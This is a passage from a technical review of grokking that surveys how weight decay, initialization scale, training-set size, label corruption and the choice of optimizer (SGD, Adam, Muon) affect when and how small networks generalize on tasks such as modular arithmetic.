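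*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking: Interpolation followed by Riemannian Norm Minimisation* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes the two stages without assuming a large initialization. In the first stage, the weights follow almost the same path as they would without weight decay and reach a set of solutions that fit the data. Then, at times of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, they drift along this set in whichever direction shrinks them fastest. The drift is slow because only the decay moves the weights along the set. The proof takes the limit of very small λ and requires the weights to converge when there is no decay. This rules out most classification tasks, where the weights of a network that fits the data perfectly keep growing.

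In one of their experiments, the model had to complete a 20 × 20 matrix from half its entries. The full matrix was a sum of three simple patterns, but the model first fitted the known entries with many. During the drift, from about time 100 with λ = 0.001, all but three faded, and the remaining three approached the true ones. Boursier and colleagues stress that their theorem concerns only the path of the weights. Whether the drift improves predictions depends on the task.

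Kumar and colleagues produced grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, which neither theory explains. Their network had to learn the square of a weighted sum of its inputs, but its initial features were mostly linear. Training first pushed it towards a linear fit, and its error on new data rose. Later its units became more aligned with this weighted sum, and the error fell. The overall size of the weights increased during training, so shrinking weights cannot be the cause.

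They then controlled the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, without changing the initial weights. A large constant made the network lazier and lengthened the delay, while a small one removed it. The same intervention nearly eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and in a network that classifies handwritten digits. These experiments are strong evidence that laziness controls the delay. The transformer and digit results do not show that weight decay is irrelevant, because both experiments modified earlier setups that used it.

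Whether a network groks also depends on how well its initial features suit the task. Kumar and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different labels. It generalized at once when its initial features could fit the labels easily, grokked when they could fit them moderately well, and never generalized when they could fit them only badly. A large initialization should therefore cause grokking only when the lazy solution is poor and there is enough data to learn a better one.

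### Maps over weight decay, learning rate and scale

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, drew some of the first phase diagrams for these conditions. They sorted runs by when accuracy passed 90% on the training data and on unseen data:

| Phase | Fits the training data within 100,000 steps | Generalizes within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
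| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Their toy model stored a number for each symbol, added the two numbers, and passed the sum to a decoder, a small network that produced the answer. The model could generalize by arranging the symbols evenly along a line. The stored numbers for 6 and 8 then have the same sum as those for 5 and 9, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right. The decoder could instead memorize an answer for every sum before the symbols were evenly arranged.

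The axes of the maps were the decoder's learning rate, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², and its weight decay, from 0 to 10 or 20. At high learning rates, the network memorized the training data when decay was weak and failed to fit it when decay was strong. Grokking occurred in the region between comprehension and memorization. The same four phases appeared for ordinary addition and for permutations of three objects. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, however, moderate decay sped up generalization, unlike in the toy model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformer's much larger embeddings explain the difference, but they did not test this.

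Comprehension and grokking may produce the same algorithm at different speeds, and the 1,000-step cutoff between them is arbitrary. The maps therefore show how quickly networks generalize under given conditions, and only indirectly which algorithm they learn.

*Omnigrok* (2022) proposes that networks generalize best when the overall size of their weights lies in a "Goldilocks zone". Larger weights can fit the training data equally well but generalize worse. A network initialized above this zone therefore fits its data quickly but generalizes well only after weight decay shrinks its weights. The experiments induced grokking by enlarging the initial weights, including on tasks other than arithmetic.

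The experiments are consistent with the lazy–rich account, but weight size is a doubtful explanation for generalization. Lyu and colleagues point out that in many networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every classification unchanged, so size alone cannot make a classifier good or bad. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), two networks trained on different amounts of data generalized very differently, although their weight sizes followed largely the same curve. Size probably matters mainly because large initial weights make training lazy.

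### Fitted exponents and late collapse

Two studies from 2026 measure how fast generalization speeds up as weight decay increases. Kataria trained networks with two inner layers on modular addition and division, and fitted the number of steps T until accuracy on unseen data passed 95%:

T ∝ H^(−0.27) · D^(−2.04) · η^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

| Condition | Range | Effect of doubling it on T |
|---|---|---|
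| Width H | 128 to 512 | × 0.83 |
| Share of the table used for training D | 0.3 to 0.97 | × 0.24 |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 to 0.03 | × 0.71 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 to 3 | × 0.64 |

D, which the paper calls "data complexity", is the share of the table in the training data. The formula accounts for 73% of the variation in log T across 297 runs. It treats the conditions as independent, but they are not quite independent, since weight decay made less difference when the training data included more of the table.

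If the drift described by Boursier and colleagues took up nearly all of the training time, the exponent for λ would be about −1. Several features of the study could bring it closer to zero. T includes the time taken to fit the training data, and some networks generalized almost immediately. The fitted curve also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalized after 150,000 steps, which were most common with weak decay. Leaving them out removes some of the longest times from that end of the range and flattens the curve.

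Kataria's data do not support the paper's claim of a sharp boundary near λ = 1, below which the network stays in its memorizing state. Nearly all runs at λ = 1 or above generalized, but so did many below it. At one setting with λ = 0.3, all five seeds generalized after an average of 1,360 steps. The study tested only four values of λ, each about three times the last, so it cannot distinguish a sharp boundary from a gradual one. The simplest explanation is that weaker decay delays generalization, sometimes past the step limit.

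Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, used 13 values of λ on a four-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97 from half the table. In 210 runs, the estimated value at which half of them generalized was λ_c = 0.0158. Above this value, the time to generalize followed

T ∝ (λ − λ_c)^(−0.757)

Typical times fell from 1,090 passes through the data at λ = 0.1 to 83 at λ = 2. This exponent applies to the distance of λ above the threshold λ_c, whereas Kataria's applies to λ itself, but the two quantities are nearly equal when λ is much larger than λ_c. Both exponents are between −1 and 0.

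The threshold varies with the architecture and training setup. Verma found 0.051 for a fully connected network and 0.037 for an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time. Even the same small transformer had a threshold of 0.0077 when the runs covered four operations and were limited to 10,000 passes. Too much weight decay also caused failure. At λ = 10, all the attention heads became identical and the network failed. A transformer with 85 million weights collapsed in the same way at λ = 1, where one with 0.8 million generalized reliably.

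Some networks that had generalized failed much later. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 passes, with five seeds at each strength of weight decay (λ). Accuracy held in all five runs at λ = 0.1, four at 0.5, three at 1 and four at 2. In one run at λ = 1, accuracy on unseen sums fell to 46%. Verma links late collapse to stronger decay, but the evidence is weak. If the four failures had been spread at random over the 20 runs, there would still be a 28% chance that none occurred at the weakest setting. The failures show that a map drawn at one point in training may not describe the final state.

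### Rules and memorized answers in composite functions

Initialization scale can also determine which solution a network learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers to apply two simple operations in succession. A network can learn each operation separately and combine them, which also works for combinations missing from the training data, or it can memorize the overall result for each combination. Transformers with small initial weights learned the separate operations, while those with large initial weights memorized the results.

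The researchers set the typical size of a layer's initial weights to 1/n^γ, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. With 400 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 shrinks the typical weight from 0.05 to 0.0025. They found that the rule-based solutions were less complex, and suggest that a bias towards low complexity leads networks to learn each operation on its own. In the worked equation, small initial values also give the simpler solution, but this is only an analogy because the theorem of Woodworth and colleagues does not cover transformers.

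### Whether weight decay is necessary

Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. This appears to contradict Kumar and colleagues, who observed it in a regression task without weight decay. Much of the conflict comes from whether the definition of grokking requires the training error to reach exactly zero. In regression, plain gradient descent stops changing the network once the training error is exactly zero, so any later improvement requires some other influence, such as weight decay. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the training error was low but not yet zero, and the small remaining gradient was enough to change the features slowly, so the network could generalize late without weight decay.

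In classification, by contrast, the usual loss never reaches zero. It uses the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. A network can always lower this loss by widening the gap between the right logit and the wrong ones, so in theory training never stops. Lyu and colleagues found that their network for modular addition eventually generalized perfectly without weight decay, but gradually.

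*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) shows that rounding can stop training early. Computers usually store these numbers with about seven significant digits. Once the correct answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's by about 17, adding the wrong answer's exponential no longer changes the softmax sum. If this happens for every wrong answer, the computed loss is exactly zero and the example stops contributing to training. The paper calls this softmax collapse. Weight decay can prevent it by keeping the logits small, which may explain why many networks seemed to need weight decay to grok.

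The researchers tested this explanation by removing the rounding problem. Calculating the softmax to about sixteen digits postponed the collapse and let accuracy on unseen data rise further. When they instead replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, both fully connected networks and transformers grokked on the common test tasks without any regularization. A failure to generalize without decay is therefore weak evidence that decay is necessary, unless the experimenter has ruled out rounding errors.

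Grokking does not seem to require the weights to shrink, either. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) enlarged the initial weights eightfold, held their overall size constant and used no weight decay, and the network still grokked. Their results are preliminary, with five seeds per setting.

In the parentheses experiment, weight decay changed the proportions of networks that learned each rule, but Gromov's networks for modular addition learned the expected waves without it.

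## Amount and quality of training data

The share of the table used for training strongly affects how long a network takes to generalize. Power and colleagues measured this for products of permutations of five objects, a table with 14,400 entries. When the training data covered 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes the median time five to eight times longer. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With much more data, accuracy on unseen entries rose together with training accuracy.

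This is far steeper than Kataria's power law, under which going from 28% to 27% adds only about 8%. That law is based on a different kind of network and on shares of 30% or more, so it probably does not hold near the lower end.

How much data a network needs also depends on the task. Power and colleagues found that operations that give the same result in either order tended to need less data. Within their step limit, networks did not generalize on the polynomial x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of its table.

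Ootani found that the number of possible answers can matter more than the form of the calculation. When trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, all ten networks learned ab + cd modulo 8, but only four learned it modulo 10. For (a + b)(c + d), ten networks succeeded modulo 8 and three modulo 10. With 3,000 inputs, at least nine of ten networks succeeded in every case. Fewer possible answers did not always help, however. On a smaller task with 30% of the inputs, every network succeeded modulo 6 and none did modulo 5.

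Because the time to generalize rises so steeply as the dataset shrinks, any experiment with a step limit will have a smallest dataset size at which the network generalizes. That minimum might disappear with longer training, or there might be a size below which the network would never generalize.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the training objective has a true minimum when it includes weight decay. Suppose a network adds together the logits of two circuits that both fit the training data, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Raising the right answer's logit lowers the loss but usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Training can therefore lower the total penalty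 by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

The memorizing circuit has to store almost every new example separately, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. The generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The two circuits are equally efficient at the critical dataset size.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the crossing. Let the cost of a circuit be the sum of its squared weights when the right answer has a logit of 10. Suppose that memorizing costs 0.1 per example and that the rule costs 150 in total:

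| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 150 |
| 1,500 | 150 | 150 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 150 |

The critical size is 1,500. A harder rule with a penalty of 250 would raise it to 2,500. Halving the strength of weight decay halves both penalties, so the critical size stays the same.

Grokking requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but that the network learns more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths could change during training. The simulation never generalized when they made the generalizing table less efficient, and it generalized without delay when both tables could grow equally fast.

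They also measured how large the weights must be to reach a given logit in real networks trained on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorize, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the rule did not. The required weight size varied considerably between seeds, and some memorizing circuits needed smaller weights than some generalizing ones. The critical dataset size may therefore differ between runs, which would blur the boundary in an average over seeds.

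### Losing the rule, and learning part of it

If training favors the more efficient circuit, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when the dataset becomes too small. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table until they answered every sum correctly, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was below a certain size, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero. The drop was sharp and came at nearly the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. They call this ungrokking and also found it on other tasks. It differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks learn new tasks, because the only change here was the removal of examples.

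Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. Under the theory, the network may then learn either one circuit or a mixture of both, depending on how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights. A mixture should give partial accuracy on unseen sums, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six clearly ended with partial accuracy, including one at 83%. Others stayed at partial accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, and the researchers expect that many of the six would have done so too with more training. Semi-grokking is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking is.

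Some later estimates of the critical size are higher, possibly because the runs were shorter. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, put it at about 25% of the table for a one-layer transformer, but their runs lasted at most 30,000 steps. They then used distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the output probabilities of a teacher network. With a teacher trained on addition modulo 113, a student learned addition modulo 107 from 20% of the table. The student generalized without weight decay, and its weights grew during training.

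Singh and colleagues conclude that shrinking weights cannot be the main explanation for grokking, which agrees with earlier experiments on weight size. Their result is weaker evidence about the critical dataset size, because the teacher's probabilities give the student information that ordinary labels lack.

### Corrupted labels

Wrong labels make it possible to observe memorization and rule-learning in the same network, since the rule cannot produce the wrong answers. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, replaced a share of the training labels for addition modulo 97 with random numbers. Their main network had one inner layer of 500 squaring units. They varied the share of the table used for training, the share of corrupted labels and the strength of regularization, which means any method that discourages memorization, such as weight decay. They found these phases:

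| Phase | Accuracy on unseen sums | Answers to corrupted training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | high | the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | high | some wrong labels, some correct sums |
| Full inversion | high | almost all correct sums |
| Memorization | low | the wrong labels |
| Forgetting | high at first, then low | the network loses both |
| Confusion | low | only some of the wrong labels |

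Trained on half the table, with 35% of the labels corrupted, a network without weight decay learned both the rule and the wrong labels. A network with a weight decay of 5 corrected some of the wrong labels, and one with a decay of 15 corrected nearly all of them. With a decay of 15, training accuracy was only about 65%, because the rule disagreed with the corrupted labels. A network with a decay of 20 learned the rule, then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

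The efficiency account plausibly explains these corrections. The network has to memorize each wrong label separately, and when weight decay is strong enough, memorizing one increases the weight penalty by more than it reduces the training loss.

To find out where the network stored each kind of answer, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each unit's weights followed a single wave. If s is the strength of each frequency in a list of weights, the measure is

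Σ s⁴ / (Σ s²)²

which is 1 for a single frequency and 1/n for n equally strong ones. In the coexistence phase, the units formed two groups, one with high values and one with low values. Deleting units from the lowest value upwards removed the wrong answers but left accuracy on unseen sums high. Deleting from the highest value downwards did the reverse. The two mechanisms therefore occupied largely separate units.

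Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, both left fewer memorizing units and more that followed waves. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output, left the memorizing units in place but reduced their influence.

One of these findings seems to conflict with the efficiency account, which predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay let networks generalize from a smaller share of the table. Power and colleagues similarly found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. However, both studies limited the number of training steps, and Doshi and colleagues trained their main networks for only 2,000. Because weight decay speeds up generalization, it can let networks generalize from less data within the step limit, even if the minimum they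 would need with unlimited training stays the same.

ReLU networks separate memorization and generalization into different units less cleanly. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained them on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels corrupted. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit gave nearly perfect accuracy on unseen sums, even at the highest level of corruption. Selecting whole units helped much less, so individual units must have contained parts of both the memorizing and generalizing mechanisms. The networks also fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones.

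Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found traces of the rule even in networks that failed to generalize. With 30% of the labels corrupted, ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 97 answered only 0.40% of unseen sums correctly, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop measured the main frequency and phases of each unit and replaced its weights with ideal waves. The rebuilt networks averaged 95.8% accuracy over 15 seeds. This method assumes the general form of the solution, but a check with random weights indicated that the form alone did not account for this accuracy.

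These results complicate the use of accuracy as an order parameter, because a network with low accuracy on unseen data may still have learned much of the rule, even though the rule does not control its output.

### Model size and data on one diagram

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the efficiency account to networks of different sizes. Their diagram plots two quantities against model size. The number of training examples a network can memorize rises with its size, while the critical dataset size fell with model size in their experiments. A one-layer transformer of width 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 sums modulo 113, while one of width 32 needed 4,000.

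The two curves divide the diagram into zones:

- Above the memorization curve, there is too much data to memorize. The network memorizes part of the data and then starts to generalize because that is the only way to reduce the loss further. Huang and colleagues call this progression.
- Below both curves, the network memorizes everything and does not generalize.
- Below the memorization curve but above the critical size, the network groks.
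- Close to the critical size, it generalizes only partly.

The total size of the weights fell during grokking and rose during progression. This fits the account, since weight decay drives the change in grokking and the remaining training error drives it in progression.

The diagram also predicts double descent, in which the error on new data falls, rises and falls again as models get larger. With 2,600 training sums, small networks could not memorize them all and learned some of the rule. Networks of width 24 to 40 memorized all the sums and scored zero on unseen ones. Still wider networks began to generalize again. With 4,000 or more sums, accuracy rose steadily with width because no network in the series was in the memorizing zone.

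Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by making the rule harder, which should raise the critical size. With 3,000 examples, accuracy dipped only slightly on addition. On (a + b)² modulo 113, it fell to zero at width 24, as predicted.

They do not derive the fall in critical size with width, and the basic efficiency account does not imply it. Wider networks also tend to generalize faster, so the length of training may explain part of the pattern.

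Data from another task can also change how large a network must be to generalize. When Huang and colleagues added thousands of randomly labelled subtractions to the training data, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalized on addition. They suggest that the subtractions took up capacity that smaller networks would otherwise have used for the addition rule. The exact factor is uncertain because they tested only a few network sizes and reported the best of three runs at each.

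### Efficiency or speed of learning

The efficiency account assumes that the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorizes, but does not explain why. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured both speeds in transformers of many sizes. They recorded how long each model took to generalize on modular division from half the table, and how long the same model took to fit an equal number of randomly labelled examples.

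Small models generalized before they memorized and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the data. As models grew, memorization sped up more than generalization and eventually became faster. For p = 113, the measured capacity implies that about 55,000 weights are enough to memorize the training data, but the fitted curves for memorization and generalization time cross only at about 250,000 weights. The curves give about 120 passes through the data to generalize and 210 to memorize with 200,000 weights, and about 57 and 25 with 400,000.

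Across ten primes, this crossing almost perfectly predicted the order of the model sizes at which consistent grokking began, although those sizes were about 32% smaller than predicted. It was also a better predictor than capacity alone. With only ten primes, though, predictors that all rise with p are hard to tell apart.

Song and Ye also predicted that above p ≈ 168 the curves would no longer cross, so no model size would consistently grok. They still found delays in all ten seeds at some model sizes for p = 173, 181 and 191, but not for 193, 197 or 199. Consistent grokking did disappear at larger p, but the predicted threshold was too low.

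*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay before generalization to random variation between batches of training examples. In simplified linear networks, this noise eventually pushed training out of a state where it was stuck. The waiting time grew exponentially with batch size divided by learning rate. Grokking doesn't always require this noise, because Kataria's networks generalized late even though they used every training example at every step.

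Explanations based on speed and efficiency are compatible if speed determines which algorithm a network learns first and efficiency determines which one it keeps. They conflict only if speed is also claimed to determine which one it keeps. Ungrokking is evidence against that claim, because the network abandons a rule it has already learned.

A direct test would train a new network on a fixed dataset below the critical size, under conditions where it learns the rule before it can memorize. The network should keep the rule if speed determines the outcome, and later lose it if efficiency does. Such conditions may be hard to find, because smaller datasets usually make memorization faster and generalization slower. A more practical test would repeat the ungrokking experiment without weight decay. If efficiency is responsible, the network should then keep the rule or lose it much more slowly.

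The efficiency account does not explain the late failures that Verma observed. Those networks also lost a rule without any change in the data, but they trained on half the table, well above the estimated critical sizes.

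## Optimizer and learning rate

Most of the theory about initialization and weight decay describes gradient descent, but experimenters usually train transformers with Adam or, more recently, Muon. All three optimizers use the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, but they update the weights differently. When many sets of weights fit the training data, the choice of optimizer can affect which set training reaches.

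### From gradient to step

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, scaled by the learning rate η, so a weight with twice the gradient moves twice as far. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed from a small batch of examples.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

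s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m/(√s + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. Dividing by √s removes most of the gradient's scale, so if the slope stays constant, the weight moves by η at every step, however steep the slope is. Adam therefore resembles sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss.

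Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction in the input to one direction in the output. A pattern's strength is its singular value. Muon averages recent gradients, then sets all the nonzero singular values of this average to 1, or close to it.

Suppose that the gradient is a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, the first steps are:

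| Optimizer | Rows of the step | Strengths of the two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| Sign descent, or Adam's first step | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

Gradient descent favours the stronger pattern, Muon treats both equally, and sign descent happens to remove the weaker one.

The equation 2u + v = 2, used earlier to show the effect of initialization scale, also shows how the solution depends on the optimizer. This time u and v are the weights, and both start at zero. The slope for u is always twice the slope for v, so gradient descent moves u twice as far and ends at (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Sign descent moves both equally and ends near (0.67, 0.67), the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. It doesn't settle exactly there because its fixed-size steps overshoot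 and bounce around the point. Adam also keeps u and v equal, since dividing by √s cancels the factor of 2.

However, Adam's solution depends on the choice of variables. Rotating the axes gives the new variables r = (2u + v)/√5 and q = (u − 2v)/√5, and the equation becomes √5 · r = 2. The loss now has no slope along q, so Adam changes only r and ends at (u, v) = (0.8, 0.4), as gradient descent does.

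In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested the effect of this dependence on a larger problem. The model had to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix made of three patterns from too few measurements to determine it uniquely. It represented the matrix as the product of two others, whose shared internal axes can rotate without changing the product. Such rotations affect Adam and four other optimizers, but not gradient descent, Muon or two others.

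All nine fitted the measurements. At each optimizer's best learning rate, every run in the unaffected group came closer to the true matrix than any run in the affected group, but only narrowly. The worst relative error in the unaffected group was 0.313, and the best in the affected group was 0.337. Adam did much worse, with errors of 0.56 to 0.58 across a 100-fold range of learning rates. When Singh gradually replaced Adam's separate averages of squared gradients with one shared average, the error fell from 0.570 to 0.201. This is good evidence that Adam reaches a different solution because it scales each weight separately.

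### The margin each optimizer maximizes

In classification, the weights can keep growing, so the question is which direction they take. The answer involves the margin, the gap between right and wrong answers at a fixed weight size. "Size" can mean several things, and the optimizer determines which one matters. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that training tends towards a large margin under these measures:

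| Optimizer | Measure of the weights' size |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | square root of the sum of squares |
| Adam, or sign descent with momentum | largest absolute weight |
| Muon | largest singular value in any weight matrix |

With momentum, the optimizer follows an average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. The first two rows match the two solutions of the equation.

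The theorem covers networks that sort inputs into two classes and whose output is multiplied by c^L when all the weights are multiplied by c. The output must also vary smoothly with the weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squaring units. The learning rate η(t) has to meet two conditions:

- Its total over unlimited time is infinite, so that training never runs out of movement.
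- It falls faster than t^(1/L − 1).

For a network with one inner layer of squaring units, L is 3, so the rate must fall faster than t^(−2/3). Schedules proportional to t^(−0.8) or 1/t qualify. A constant rate fails because it doesn't fall at all, and 1/t² fails because it falls so fast that its total is finite. For Adam, the rate must also never rise. Without momentum and with infinitely small steps, the schedule would change only the speed of training, not its path. With momentum, the rate has to fall fast enough for the average of recent gradients to match the current one.

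The proof assumes that steps are infinitely small, that Adam has no ε term, and that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin. Like the result of Lyu and colleagues on weight decay, it guarantees only that the limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin.

Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction by training small networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even, with ten seeds and a learning rate proportional to t^(−0.8). Each type of optimizer achieved the largest margin by its own measure, even in ReLU networks. But a margin does not identify an algorithm. Morwani and colleagues needed a separate proof to show that maximizing the margin leads to waves in modular addition, and their measure of size was different from all three in the table.

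### One feature at a time or all at once

The optimizer can also affect which features of the data a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed points in a plane, where one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but a bent boundary does better. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a two-layer ReLU network trained with gradient descent learns the straight line and uses only the horizontal position, while one trained with sign descent learns a bent boundary and uses both coordinates. With the cluster positions from one of their simulations, the straight line misclassifies about 0.6% of points and the bent boundary about 0.07%.

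They then compared SGD with Adam on six benchmarks that contain spurious features, cues that predict the answer in most training examples but are unreliable elsewhere. Adam did better on all six. In four of them (Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments), they measured accuracy on the group of test examples that the network did worst on, such as water birds photographed on land. In another, Dominoes, each image combined a simple digit with a more complex photograph, and the network had to rely on the photograph. The results suggest that SGD learns the simplest useful cue and neglects the others.

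A preference for simple features can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies a two-layer linear network that has to learn several patterns of different strengths. Gradient descent starting from tiny weights takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a pattern of strength s. A simplified Muon, without momentum, builds up all the patterns at the same speed and completes each in time proportional to √s.

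Suppose the strengths are 4 and 1, and both patterns start at one millionth. Under gradient descent, the stronger pattern reaches half its final size at time 1.9, when the weaker one is still at about 0.00004. Under simplified Muon, the two stay equal until the weaker one is complete at time 1, and the stronger one finishes at time 2. The time units differ between the optimizers, so only the order is comparable. Unlike simplified Muon, gradient descent therefore passes through a stage where it has learned only the stronger pattern.

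To see whether the same happens in a nonlinear network, the researchers added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit image, at a position that indicated the correct label. Networks trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit, while those trained with Muon came to rely more on the pixel. As the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon networks overtook the SGD networks at recognizing digits without it. This helps to reconcile their findings with "The Rich and the Simple", because learning one feature at a time is an advantage when the reliable feature is stronger than the spurious one and a disadvantage when it is weaker.

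Two other tasks tested whether networks find a rule that several cases share. In the first, a linear network translated between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. When trained with SGD, the network also translated the other 35 correctly. When trained with simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations equally well but failed on the rest, and its shared layer used many more patterns than the four the task required.

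In the second task, a two-layer transformer continued sequences that went round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but after training with full Muon it did this poorly. The model relied mostly on one attention head after SGD, and more equally on both after Muon. Making the weights learn in a set order improved Muon's generalization, which supports the explanation. Changing the order of the training data did not help.

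Muon compares more favourably with Adam on larger models trained on natural data. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers and language models of up to 354 million parameters, tuning each optimizer with the same search procedure. The models trained with Muon coped better with corrupted inputs and adapted better to new tasks. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that both optimizers learned frequent classes well, but Muon learned rare ones better. Muon's equal treatment of strong and weak patterns in the gradient would explain this, since a rare class produces a weak pattern. These results do not contradict the failures on small tasks, because coping with corrupted images does not require a network to find one rule behind many cases.

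### Circuits for modular addition

Few of these studies examine which algorithm the network learned. *Grokking Can Be Steered* does so for addition modulo 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. It compares Adam with eight other optimizers, including Muon. With all nine optimizers, the networks grokked and learned a computation based on waves in a + b − c. Adding the pizza formula explained almost none of the remaining variation in the logits.

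The optimizers differed in how many units took part. If a is the size of a unit's outgoing weights, the effective number of units is

(Σa)² / Σa²

which is 256 if all the units contribute equally. Adam used about 154 units, seven other optimizers used 120 to 157, and an optimizer called Nero, which rescales the gradient of each unit separately, used about 252.

Much of this difference comes from weight decay. The researchers added the decay to the gradient before Adam divided it by √s. A unit with a small gradient therefore still takes a full-sized step, but that step is mostly decay and shrinks the unit's weights. When the researchers gave all first-layer units gradients of equal size, the effective number rose from 154 to 254. Adjusting only the decay for each unit had the same effect, while adjusting the gradient and the decay together had none. With AdamW, a variant that applies decay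 separately from the gradient, the network used about 233 units. Differences between optimizers can therefore come partly from how they apply weight decay.

Circuit size also affected later learning. Networks with small circuits learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data, compared with 1,540 for networks that used nearly all their units and 1,410 for new networks. Most of the advantage came from the spare units, which the new task could use.

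The experiment is a weak test of whether the optimizer can affect whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. All the networks received the two numbers side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks of this kind look like clocks even without attention. A better test would use transformers with an attention rate near the boundary between the two algorithms.

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 97. After training with AdamW, a few frequencies dominated the embedding, while Muon left the frequencies nearly equal in strength. On a scale where lower values mean a more even spread, the embedding scored 0.085 with AdamW and 0.022 with Muon. It had changed by about the same amount in both cases, so Muon had not left it in its random starting state. AdamW trained the embedding even in the Muon runs,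 so the difference must have come indirectly, from the matrices that Muon trained. But this measure averages over the whole embedding, and Wang did not trace the circuit, so the network may have used the same algorithm with more frequencies.

Studies that measure only how long networks take to grok reach conflicting results. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports that networks grokked after an average of 103 passes through the data with Muon and 153 with AdamW. In the main comparison in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks took at least 7,450 passes with Muon and at most 1,550 with Adam, using the same learning rate and decay for both. Neither result establishes which optimizer is faster when each has its best settings.

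### Learning rate and schedule

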